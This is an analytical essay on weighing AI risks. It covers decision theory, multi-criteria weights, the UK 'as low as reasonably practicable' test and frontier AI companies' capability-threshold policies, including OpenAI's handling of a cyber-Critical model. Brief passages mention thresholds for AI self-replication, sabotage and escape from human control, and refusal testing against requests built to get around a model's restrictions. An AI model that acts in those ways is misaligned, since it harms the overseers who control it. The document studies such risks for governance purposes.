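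His argument depends on what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that Y is better than X, but not false that X is better than Y, then X is better. To defend it, he imagines naming a suburb of Canberra after the greater of two Australians, Exe and Wye. If it is false that Wye was greater but not false that Exe was, the suburb should obviously be named after Exe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics have found many counterexamples to the principle, which weakens the case for treating every hard choice as a vague one.

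The theories differ over whether choosing P or Q could be justified. If the two are on a par, a regulator may be justified in choosing either. If they are incomparable, Chang thinks the comparison can't justify either choice, whereas Amartya Sen requires only that the chosen option not be worse than any other. Vagueness may be the easiest for a regulator to handle, because legislators often set a precise cutoff where the boundary is vague, such as 18 for adulthood.

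### Can someone exploit a regulator that won't rank?

Many economists and decision theorists hold that a rational person must be able to rank any two options or be indifferent between them, a rule they call completeness. A money pump is a series of trades meant to show that anyone who violates such a rule can end up paying for nothing.

In the simplest version, as with the AI releases V, X and Y, a regulator makes a series of swaps between options it can't rank and ends up with something worse than it started with. It might let a company replace P with Q, which it can't rank against P, and later replace Q with P−, a slightly worse version of P that it can't rank against Q either.

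*Money-Pump Arguments* points out that this is a poor way to exploit anyone, because the regulator could just as reasonably refuse the second change. It therefore develops a version in which the victim must lose. Suppose the company already runs P, and a software supplier is about to make four offers in this order:

1. Keep P for a fee of $1 million, with no more offers.
2. Keep P for a fee of $2 million, with no more offers.
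3. Switch to Q free.
4. Switch to Q for $1 million.

A company that refuses all four offers keeps P for free. But suppose it can't rank P against Q even after these fees, and it avoids risking a worse result when there is no prospect of a better one. It might then accept or refuse the fourth offer, which is Q for $1 million. It would accept the third, which is Q for free, because refusing would risk paying $1 million for Q with no prospect of anything it prefers to free Q. At the second offer, it is therefore choosing between P for $2 million and Q for free, and it might take either. Refusing the first offer would risk paying $2 million for P, with no prospect of anything it prefers to P for $1 million. It therefore accepts the first offer and pays $1 million for P, which it could have kept for free.

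This argument assumes that a choice should depend only on the options still available. Otherwise, the company could resolve never to accept something worse than an option it has already turned down. It would then refuse the fourth offer if it had refused the third, and the rest of the trap would fail. *Money-Pump Arguments* treats past options as sunk costs that should no longer matter. *There are no coherence theorems* replies that money pumps prove nothing without substantive assumptions, and calls one crucial assumption likely false.

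It seems reasonable for a regulator to consider its past choices, since it keeps records and companies expect it to treat similar cases alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broome's response to repeated career changes is that someone who chooses law over music has also rejected any worse career in music, unless she disowns her first choice. Similarly, a regulator that replaced P with Q could record that it had also ruled out anything worse than P. Money pumps are a good reason to keep such a record, but not to pretend that P and Q can be ranked precisely.

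### Scores and swing weights

The regulator still has to choose. Multi-criteria decision analysis covers methods for comparing options on several criteria with no common unit. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out much of the theory in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. In their additive model, each option gets a score on each criterion, often from 0 to 100, and its overall value is the weighted sum:

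$$V = w_1v_1 + w_2v_2 + \dots + w_nv_n$$

Here each *v* is a score, each *w* is the weight of that criterion, and the weights add up to 1.

For the company's safeguards, let a misuse score of 0 mean $1 billion of damage a year and 100 mean none. A privacy score of 0 means that the company stores conversations from all 50 million users, and 100 means that it stores none. If every dollar and every user counts equally, P scores 80 on misuse and 20 on privacy, and Q scores 50 and 70. With a weight of *w* on misuse, the two are equal when

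$$80w + 20(1 - w) = 50w + 70(1 - w)$$

This gives *w* = 0.625. P wins if misuse has a higher weight, and Q wins if it has a lower one.

The right weights for misuse and privacy depend on what the scales cover, so it would be a mistake to ask a panel how important the two are in general. In swing weighting, the panel imagines the worst case on both scales, with $1 billion of damage and everyone's conversations stored, and picks the scale it would rather move all the way to 100. Suppose it picks misuse and gives that improvement 100 points. If it gives the privacy improvement 50 points, the weight on misuse is 100/150, or about 0.67, and P scores higher overall. If it gives the privacy improvement 70 points, the weight on misuse is about 0.59 and Q scores higher.

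Suppose the panel instead gave misuse a weight of 0.6 because it seemed "somewhat more important". Q would win by 58 to 56. An analyst might then redraw the scales so that 0 and 100 marked the worse and better of the two safeguards. P would score 100 on misuse and 0 on privacy, and Q would score the reverse. P would now win by 60 to 40, although neither the safeguards nor the panel's opinion had changed. With swing weighting, the panel would have reconsidered its weights for the narrower scales.

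Adding up the scores also requires the criteria to be independent in a certain sense. With three or more criteria, Keeney and Raiffa require that the amount of one criterion people would give up for another not depend on the remaining criteria. With two, the scores can be added if an improvement in one is worth the same whatever the level of the other. That could easily fail here, because if thieves can use stored conversations for blackmail, preventing break-ins matters more when the company stores more of them. The analyst could count the blackmail as part of the misuse damage, or use a more complicated formula.

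### Do weights bring back the exchange rate?

One point on the misuse scale represents $10 million, and one point on the privacy scale represents 500,000 users. Any choice of weights for the two scales therefore implies a dollar value for not storing one user's data for a year.

| Weight on misuse | Value of P | Value of Q | Implied price per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 60 | $20 |
| 0.625 | 57.5 | 57.5 | $12 |
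| 0.75 | 65 | 55 | $6.67 |

The $12 is the extra $300 million of damage that P prevents, divided by the 25 million extra people whose conversations it stores. So weights do supply the exchange rate that was said to be missing, even if nobody on the panel mentions money.

If privacy and money are incommensurable, the panel can't be discovering a rate of substitution between them, because, as Chang explains, values with no common unit have no such rate. But she also notes that Aristotle, who denied that money could measure all values, hinted that an agreed currency might be good enough "for practical purposes". A weight could likewise be a rate that somebody chooses and can defend.

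The chosen rate is also much narrower than a general value for privacy, since it applies to one decision over a stated range. The panel doesn't need to agree on it exactly. For example, a member who gives misuse a weight of 0.3 and another who gives it 0.6 would both prefer Q.

A regulator could decide each case by judgement instead of using weights, but it would risk being inconsistent. Suppose it approves one scheme that stores 10 million people's conversations to prevent $50 million of fraud, and rejects another that stores the same number to prevent $150 million. If the schemes are otherwise alike, reversing both decisions would prevent an extra $100 million of fraud with no more loss of privacy. The original decisions are therefore a mistake even if fraud and privacy loss can't be measured on a common scale. Writing down a weight makes such mistakes easier to avoid.

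### Outranking without full compensation

In the additive model, a large enough gain on one criterion can make up for almost any loss on another. People who find that unacceptable may prefer outranking methods, such as the ELECTRE family that the French mathematician Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s. These use weights more like votes. In a simple version, P outranks Q if it passes two tests:

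- The criteria on which P does at least as well as Q carry enough of the total weight, such as 60%.
- P doesn't trail Q by more than a set amount, such as 40 points, on any criterion.

The second test is a veto. If misuse has 90% of the weight, P wins under the additive model, by 74 to 52. But P trails Q by 50 points on privacy, so the veto stops it from outranking Q. Q trails P by only 30 points on misuse, which doesn't trigger the veto, but Q can't outrank P either because it leads only on privacy, which has 10% of the weight. The method therefore leaves the pair undecided. That may describe the conflict accurately, but the company still has to choose a safeguard.

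With more options, outranking can also produce cycles. Suppose the regulator adds a third criterion, how easily honest users can get help with security work, and gives all three equal weight. It also considers two more safeguards, R and S.

| Safeguard | Misuse | Privacy | Help for honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Q | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| R | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| S | 10 | 45 | 70 |

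Without a veto, P outranks Q because it does better on two of the three criteria. For the same reason, Q outranks R and R outranks P. A 40-point veto would remove this cycle, but only by leaving all three unranked.

Some methods turn these results into a full ranking by subtracting each option's losses from its wins. If P and Q are the only options, P ranks first. Adding R makes all three tie. If the regulator then adds S, which is worse than R on every criterion, Q has two wins and one loss while P has one win and two losses. Q now ranks above P, although P still beats Q in a direct comparison. A company could exploit this rank reversal by proposing a safeguard it never intended to use. The additive model avoids this problem if the scales and weights stay fixed.

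### Weights in studies of AI harm

Recent studies have used related methods to rank AI harms and models, though not to choose between safeguards like P and Q. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) used 816 expert annotations of AI incidents. They ranked nine groups of people by how serious it is when AI harms them, from artists at the bottom to the general public at the top, and called this order illustrative. They then scored each kind of harm from 0 to 1, with higher scores for harms that fell on groups near the top. Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, and financial and business harm lowest, at 0.51.

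To test the ranking, Vei and colleagues randomly swapped neighbouring groups up to five times. The order of the harms barely changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. But five swaps are a mild test, since it takes 36 to reverse nine groups completely. Someone who thought harm to vulnerable people was the most serious, and harm to government the least, could disagree with the original order by more than five swaps. When the researchers allowed any order of the groups, the score for political and economic harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86.

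The method needs only a ranking of the nine groups, which Vei and colleagues present as an advantage over arbitrary numbers. But their formula in effect averages the ranks and rescales the result, so it treats the groups as evenly spaced. It also ignores how badly each person was hurt, so an artist's broken leg counts for less than a minor nuisance to the general public.

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei later extended this kind of index to several dimensions at once in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), using incident data from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms had the highest values. These values measure how concentrated the harm is, so they don't show how much of one harm a regulator should accept to prevent another.

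*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) scores the risk of AI agents copying themselves, using one weight for frequency and another for severity. Changing the weights from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.5 and 0.5 lowered one model's score from 0.68 to 0.59 and barely affected how the models were classified. This is limited evidence that the choice of weights is unimportant, because in one of the two test settings the four listed models ranked in the same order on frequency and severity, so no weights could have changed their order. P and Q rank in opposite orders on misuse and privacy, so the weights can determine which ranks higher overall.

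All these weights and rankings came from researchers. Gasiola and colleagues suggest that past court rulings could reveal how judges weigh one right against another. Suppose a court allowed a company to store 20 million people's conversations to prevent $500 million of fraud, but ruled that preventing $100 million wasn't enough. If judges weighed only these two things, the rulings would value the harm of storing one person's conversations at between $5 and $25. A regulator could use that range to reject many proposals, but not to choose between P and Q, because they are equally good at $12, which is within the range.

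## When is the cost of a further safeguard grossly disproportionate?

A company that has chosen one safeguard could nearly always add another, so it needs to know when it may stop. British law has a test for this. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The owner was liable unless he could prove that securing them was not "reasonably practicable", according to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary of the case. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it. The owner could omit a precaution only if that burden was in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

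The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually call this the duty to reduce risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) applies the same test to both phrases.

Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, a company would reject a safeguard that costs £150,000 and provides safety benefits worth £100,000. Under ALARP it would probably have to adopt the safeguard, because a cost 1.5 times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. HSE also ignores whether a particular company can afford the measure.

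### Three bands of risk

HSE divides risks into three bands, based on a person's yearly chance of dying.

| Band | Workers | Members of the public | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, barring exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable | Between the limits | Between the limits | Reduce the risk until further cost is grossly disproportionate |
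| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 1 million | Keep up good practice and take any further step that is reasonably practicable |

The chlorine plant just meets the limit for the public, which puts it at the top of the tolerable band. Most workplaces are well below the top. In 1999–2000, construction workers had a 1 in 21,438 chance of dying at work, about a twentieth of the limit for workers. The gross-disproportion test, rather than the upper limits, therefore decides most cases.

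The figures apply only to deaths. In June 2025, HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles behind the bands.

### From good practice to a list of extras

Suppose the owner of the chlorine plant wants to show that its AI controller meets the ALARP test. The owner starts with good practice, meaning standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law, such as those for storing chlorine and detecting leaks. For everyday hazards, meeting these standards is usually enough.

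The owner then asks two questions from HSE's withdrawn guidance for major-hazard sites: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The answers to the first might include a second shut-off valve, smaller tanks and a rule that a person must approve certain commands. For each one, the owner compares the benefit with the cost of installing and running it. The cost includes lost production, minus any savings. If several options have costs that are not grossly disproportionate to their benefits, the owner must adopt the option or combination that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper and almost as safe.

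### How large a disproportion is gross?

The disproportion factor is the highest ratio of cost to benefit at which a company must still adopt a measure. HSE has no formula for it, but inspectors use rules of thumb. Nuclear inspectors start from figures that HSE gave the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. For other hazardous installations, HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* sets the factor at 1 or possibly 2 near the bottom of the tolerable band, and at least 10 at the top.

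HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a plant with 25 years left to run and a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion each year. It calculates the benefit of eliminating that risk by multiplying the number of people affected by the value of protecting each person, at 2003 values, and by the 25 in 100,000 chance of an explosion over the plant's remaining life.

| Effect | People | Value per person | Expected benefit |
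|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

With a factor of 3, the company must spend up to about £27,800 to eliminate the risk. It would have to buy a £20,000 device that eliminated the risk, but could refuse a £50,000 one. If the £20,000 device only halved the risk, the limit would fall to about £13,900 and the company could refuse it. HSE's calculation uses a factor of 10, which raises the limit for eliminating the risk to about £93,000.

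These sums look small for an accident that kills 20 people because the chance of it happening in 25 years is only about 1 in 4,000. That chance is also the least certain figure in the calculation. HSE warns that estimates of how often accidents happen may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, which would change the limit by more than the choice between a disproportion factor of 3 and one of 10.

### Deciding without a price for every harm

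A company can compare safeguards by their cost per death prevented. Suppose an alarm costs £2 million and would prevent four deaths on average, while a second valve costs £6 million and would prevent one. The alarm costs £500,000 per death prevented and the valve £6 million, so the alarm ranks first whatever value the company places on preventing a death. The same method works for other harms. For example, a company can compare privacy safeguards by the cost of keeping one more user's conversations private.

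The ranking doesn't show whether the company must also buy the valve, so HSE divides the cost per death averted by the value of preventing a fatality, which was about £1 million in 2001. At a ratio of 6, the valve's cost would be grossly disproportionate for a small risk but not for one near the unacceptable band. Cost per death averted leaves out any injuries the valve would prevent.

Inspectors can instead look at the disproportion that HSE has accepted for similar hazards, or use reasoned judgement. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* describes spending £1 million to prevent five bruised knees as obviously grossly disproportionate, and spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people as obviously proportionate.

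HSE gives no probability for the explosion in the second case, so the answer is obvious only if we assume that the explosion is much more likely than the one in the checklist. If it were equally rare, eliminating it would prevent an average of 0.0375 deaths over 25 years. The cost would be about £27 million per death averted, or 20 times the 2003 value, and the company could probably refuse to pay.

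### Where the price returns

HSE's working assumption is that the people who adopted each standard of good practice struck the right balance between cost and risk. The standard therefore already puts a price on deaths, although a company that follows it never sees that price.

When a regulator requires one safeguard and excuses another, its decisions imply a price for the harm those safeguards would prevent, as court rulings on privacy do. In its checklist, HSE values one death the same as about 6.5 permanent injuries and counts a death from cancer double.

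A company must also compare risks when a safeguard moves risk from one person to another. HSE's example is boards that protect pedestrians from falling objects but expose the scaffolders who install them to falls. The company must control the scaffolders' risk too, and must leave the boards out if that risk would still exceed the risk the boards remove for pedestrians. Both risks are of death and injury, so the comparison is fairly easy. It would be much harder for an AI company whose fraud detector needs to store private conversations, because the company would have to compare fraud with a loss of privacy.

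### ALARP for AI

ALARP already applies to some AI systems in Britain. According to the record of a January 2026 board meeting at HSE (2026), existing law requires companies to manage workplace risks from AI. There is still no settled answer on how much the cost of safeguards should count for the most advanced general-purpose models, and Koessler and colleagues treat this as a choice about values.

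*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025), some of whose authors work at HSE, proposes a way to test whether the risk from using a complex model is ALARP. In its example, an AI model looks for defects in X-ray images of welds. A human inspector costs £350 an image and is assumed, for simplicity, to make no mistakes. The AI missed 2 of 64 cracked welds and 7 of 45 welds with small holes. A third, hybrid option sends an image to the inspector only when the AI reports one of the two more serious defects. If cracks were the only defects, the hybrid would be the best choice when more than 87.2% of the welds were sound.

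This example measures all harm in pounds, including harm from a ruptured pressure vessel. The average major failure costs £240,000, less than a fifth of HSE's 2003 value for one death, so the figure can include little allowance for deaths. The example also ranks the options by expected cost alone, without the extra weight on safety that gross disproportion requires. A company could add deaths and a disproportion factor to the method, but it would need to put a price on each death.

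*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) suggests applying the ALARP principle (as low as reasonably practicable) to frontier AI, even for hazards whose severity looks infinite. If a harm were infinite, any reduction in its probability would be worth any finite cost. No safeguard that reduced it could be grossly disproportionate, and the developer would have to keep spending until it went out of business. To avoid this, reviewers would have to use a finite estimate or rely on good practice and judgement.

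Their stronger criticism is that developers' safety arguments concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to release, when they should begin with the design. This matters for ALARP because HSE accepts that a measure may be reasonably practicable for a new plant but too expensive to add to an old one. Removing dangerous biology from the training data might cost $1 million before training, while retraining a finished model without it might cost $500 million. A developer that first applied the test just before release could reject a safeguard that it should have adopted a year earlier.

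### Vagueness, hindsight and uneven spending

Companies can reasonably complain that they don't know what "gross" means. The courts have given no authoritative guidance on how far cost must exceed benefit, and a post in *Edwards vs National Coal Board 1949*, a thread on a safety professionals' forum, notes that the House of Lords dropped the word "grossly" in a 1954 case. HSE answers that good practice settles the great majority of decisions, and that flexibility lets companies find better methods than a fixed rule would allow. This answer is persuasive for ladders and machine guards, but much less so for AI, which has little settled practice.

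Hindsight is another worry, because almost any missing safeguard looks cheap after a disaster. HSE says that companies need to consider only reasonably foreseeable hazards, and that accidents will sometimes happen even when a risk is ALARP. A company that recorded its reasons beforehand should therefore have a defence. But AI developers are sometimes surprised by what their models can do, so a court might struggle to decide what was foreseeable. HSE also expects major-hazard sites to consider some very unlikely events, such as severe earthquakes, because the consequences would be so bad.

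ALARP can also direct money to places where it saves fewer lives. At the 2003 value, a factor of 10 requires spending up to £13.4 million per death averted, while a factor of 2 requires up to £2.7 million. The £13.4 million that prevents one death at a high-risk site might prevent five at low-risk ones. The best defence of using a larger factor at high-risk sites is fairness to the people who bear unusually high risks. HSE adds that a larger factor partly makes up for imprecise estimates, which cause more harm where risks are high.

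That defence does not cover companies that simply calculate costs and benefits differently. The British rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), found that the industry could weigh safety costs and benefits more consistently, and repeated the finding in a September 2025 letter (ORR, 2025). By March 2026, the industry had strengthened its methods, according to ORR's *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2026). Part of the remedy was an improved cost-benefit tool with a built-in value for preventing a fatality, as described in *From risk to return*, published by the rail industry's safety body, RSSB. Sharing that value was part of how the railways became more consistent.

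### "Technically feasible" in the AI Act

Under Article 9 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible". Read literally, this is stricter than ALARP. Asquith called "reasonably practicable" a narrower term than "physically possible", because a company can be excused on grounds of cost. Running every answer from a medical chatbot past ten separate checking models would be technically feasible, even if it made the service ten times as expensive and prevented only one minor error a year.

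In HSE's example, such a standard would require furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory. But European courts may not read Article 9 so literally. The article covers only risks that the provider can "reasonably" reduce, and Gasiola and colleagues interpret the Act as balancing risk reduction against the burden on companies. There is a British precedent in the rules on major accidents, which require companies to take "all measures necessary" without mentioning cost. HSE treats this as the same duty as ALARP.

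A feasibility standard is attractive because it doesn't require a price for a death or a loss of privacy. But it doesn't help a company choose between storing conversations to catch criminals and deleting them to protect users, because either is feasible.

### Who must prove it while good practice is forming?

Several leading AI developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found limited evidence that these are effective in the long term. A regulator therefore can't assume that a developer has done enough by copying its competitors. HSE warns that even a universal practice may not be good practice, and Stelling and colleagues criticise one company's framework for tying its standard to industry practice instead of an absolute level of risk. A safeguard adopted by one cautious developer also doesn't become compulsory for others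 until the regulator has evaluated it.

In *Edwards*, the owner had to prove that the precaution was not reasonably practicable. For new technology, HSE likewise presumes that a company will adopt further measures unless it can show that their cost would be grossly disproportionate. Its inspectors also apply a precautionary rule when there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur and the science is too uncertain to rule a measure out on cost. That reason can be evidence or a plausible account of how the harm would happen.

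An AI developer might object that it could spend millions on a filter that does nothing, because many safeguards are as unproven as the risks. It would be fair to ask the regulator to explain why a safeguard could plausibly work, and the developer to show that it doesn't or that it costs far too much, since the developer has the model and can run the tests.

The regulator must still decide how much evidence is enough. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives the answer from how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad, the developer should release only when the chance that the model is unsafe is below about 1%. Starting from even odds, that takes at least 915 tests without a failure for a harm rate of 1%, and 92,097 for a harm rate of 0.01%. The ratio also puts a dollar value on an unsafe release.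 If a needless delay costs $50 million, that value is $5 billion, whether the model would steal money or kill people.

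## What do separate capability thresholds keep and lose?

AI companies rarely put a dollar value on the harm an unsafe release could cause. Most of their safety policies rely on capability thresholds, which are model abilities that trigger stated safeguards. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until strong protections against misuse are in place. Specialists can test for that ability without estimating how many people would die or deciding how to weigh deaths against stolen money.

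### From a threat model to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High would significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model that reaches Critical would create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

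OpenAI's High threshold for biology is based on a threat model, a description of how an ability could lead to harm. In this one, terrorists use AI to make a weapon that experts already know how to make. An AI model therefore reaches the threshold if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI compared each model only with the previous one instead of using this fixed baseline, ten models in a row could each add a little help without any of them reaching the threshold.

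OpenAI then tests how much the model could help a determined attacker, using a version that almost never refuses and has the best software tools available. Biologists and other specialists write automated tests, and OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that the model has reached the threshold. If the model passes that score, the company's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its leaders, can conclude that the model is High or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies. A low score is also inconclusive, because the same model may perform better with later tools.

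For a model rated High, staff list the ways the harm could happen, choose safeguards against each, and decide how well each safeguard must work. They might monitor users, train the model to refuse harmful requests, or give access only to people they trust. The committee recommends whether to release the model, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

### The first model at the Critical level

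OpenAI had to apply a Critical threshold for the first time in 2026. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it couldn't rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached this threshold. It tightened security and paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

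OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes further tests of the model's hacking skill. Astra scored 100% on an existing test, but it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from recently disclosed flaws. Experts also checked whether Astra could break into well-protected software. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that the model was Critical.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release of Astra on 3 September. OpenAI had strengthened the model's safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests designed to get around its restrictions, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other protections were meant to catch requests that Astra didn't refuse, and at first, only a small group of testers would be able to use it for advanced security work.

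The threshold clearly affected what OpenAI did, but it is harder to tell whether it followed its own rule. OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, but in August it paused only part of the work on Astra. OpenAI could reply that it hadn't yet confirmed the rating, and that its new security requirements were the standard. However, the announcements don't explain how an outsider could check that a 91.5% refusal rate, together with the other safeguards, was good enough.

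OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It was still promising that update in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after the first warning about Astra.

### How the policies differ

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, last revised in July 2026, covers a different set of dangers, and the EU's Code of Practice covers a third set.

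| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Thresholds for known and novel weapons | High and Critical | Tiers required |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High and Critical | Tiers required |
| AI that automates AI research | One threshold | High and Critical | No separate category |
| AI that escapes human control | One threshold, for sabotage | Under study | Tiers required |
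| Manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | Tiers required |

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework covered weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and added a level for harmful manipulation.

The EU Code lets companies write their own risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. The *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy on the website of METR, which evaluates AI models, sets tiers for four areas of risk and matches each tier with safeguards.

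The companies also differ in what they promise to do at a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026, its policy has separated what the whole industry should do from what Anthropic will do alone. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to extend at least its existing protections to more uses of its models.

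Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Under either policy, a company's response to the same test result could depend on what its competitors had done.

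OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian and EU requirements. It is separate from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) said "remains the foundation". The new framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It has none for manipulation, which OpenAI thinks it may be able to address better by monitoring models after release than by testing them beforehand.

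For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the newer document's top two tiers match the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. But the Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the newer document's definition includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The dollar figures differ by a factor of at least 200. If OpenAI had calculated its capability thresholds from the size of the harm, the newer document should have lower ones. OpenAI may apply the newer definition when it decides how much risk to accept after adding safeguards, but the same capabilities trigger those safeguards in both documents.

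### The 2024 case for limits in one unit

In 2024, when only three companies had published capability thresholds, Koessler and colleagues warned that companies could set these thresholds at unequal levels of risk. They compared capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm. If a company measured cyber and biological risk in the same unit, such as expected deaths or dollars, it could set the same limit for both. With separate capability thresholds, it might accept far more risk in one domain than in another and spend its safety budget badly.

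Later estimates suggest that the difference in harm could be large. In Righetti's model, AI help with biological attacks causes about 12,000 extra deaths a year. In his model with Halstead, AI help with computer worms causes $1 billion to $10 billion of extra damage. Both models assume AI systems similar to those at OpenAI's High thresholds for biology and cybersecurity. The biological harm is greater unless a death counts for less than about $830,000, and at Righetti's $8.75 million per death it is roughly 10 to 100 times greater. The true gap may be smaller, because an AI system at the High cybersecurity threshold could also help with ransomware and other attacks. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse to meet the same High standard in both domains, despite the estimated gap.

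Setting the same limit for every type of risk wouldn't ensure that a company spent its money well, though. Suppose cyber and biological risk each cause $1 billion of expected harm a year. If another $10 million would prevent either $50 million of the cyber harm or $500 million of the biological harm, the company should spend it on preventing biological harm, even though the two risks are equal. To make that choice, it needs to know how much harm each safeguard would prevent. Koessler and colleagues accept that a company could allocate its resources consistently by estimating risks, without setting any risk thresholds.

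Despite their argument, they advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds because estimates of AI risk were too unreliable. They wanted companies to first decide how much risk was acceptable, then model how a capability could cause harm, and set the capability threshold where the risk would exceed that limit.

Suppose a company accepts at most 600 extra expected deaths a year. Its risk model predicts 1,200 extra deaths a year for each percentage point by which AI raises the share of graduates who could make a dangerous virus, so the company sets its threshold at half a percentage point. If the prediction could be up to ten times too high or too low, the right threshold could be anywhere from 0.05 to 5 percentage points. The company's threshold would be easier to test than the risk itself, but it could still be too high or too low.

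### What has changed since

Risk estimates have become more common since 2024. OpenAI now estimates the probability and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, though it is still working out how to assess manipulation. In February, Anthropic (2026) said its new risk reports "quantify risk", but the report it published that month gave its overall ratings in words. The published estimates remain very uncertain. The top of Righetti's range for yearly deaths with AI help is about 250 times the bottom.

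Capability thresholds have become harder to test. Shortly before rewriting its policy, Anthropic concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model hadn't reached the threshold for automated AI research. But it said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

Anthropic has since revised that threshold twice. One way to reach it is for AI progress to become twice as fast, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. If a measure of computing and efficiency would normally grow 9-fold in a year, doubling the rate means it grows 81-fold (9 × 9). In July 2026, the company clarified that a model wouldn't reach the threshold if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it by as much. Applying this test requires estimating how fast progress would have been without AI, which is much closer to estimating a risk than to checking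 whether a model can break into a browser.

The 2024 advice therefore still seems right for cyberattacks, where experts can watch a model perform much of the dangerous task. It is reasonable for biology too, although testers can't safely let anyone finish making a weapon. For automated research, a capability threshold has no clear advantage over a risk estimate, since both depend on judgements about what would have happened otherwise.

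### How twelve companies' policies scored

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published scores for the safety policies of twelve AI companies. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each score, they gave a quotation and their reasons. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

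| Part of the policy | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Even the combined policy scored only 39% on analysing and evaluating risks, which includes setting a risk tolerance. No company reached 25% on that task. Stelling and colleagues note that a company without a stated tolerance still accepts some level of risk when it chooses its safeguards, but outsiders can't easily see that level and couldn't tell if the company later accepted more. So companies had adopted the capability thresholds that Koessler and colleagues recommended, but had mostly skipped deciding how much risk those thresholds should allow.

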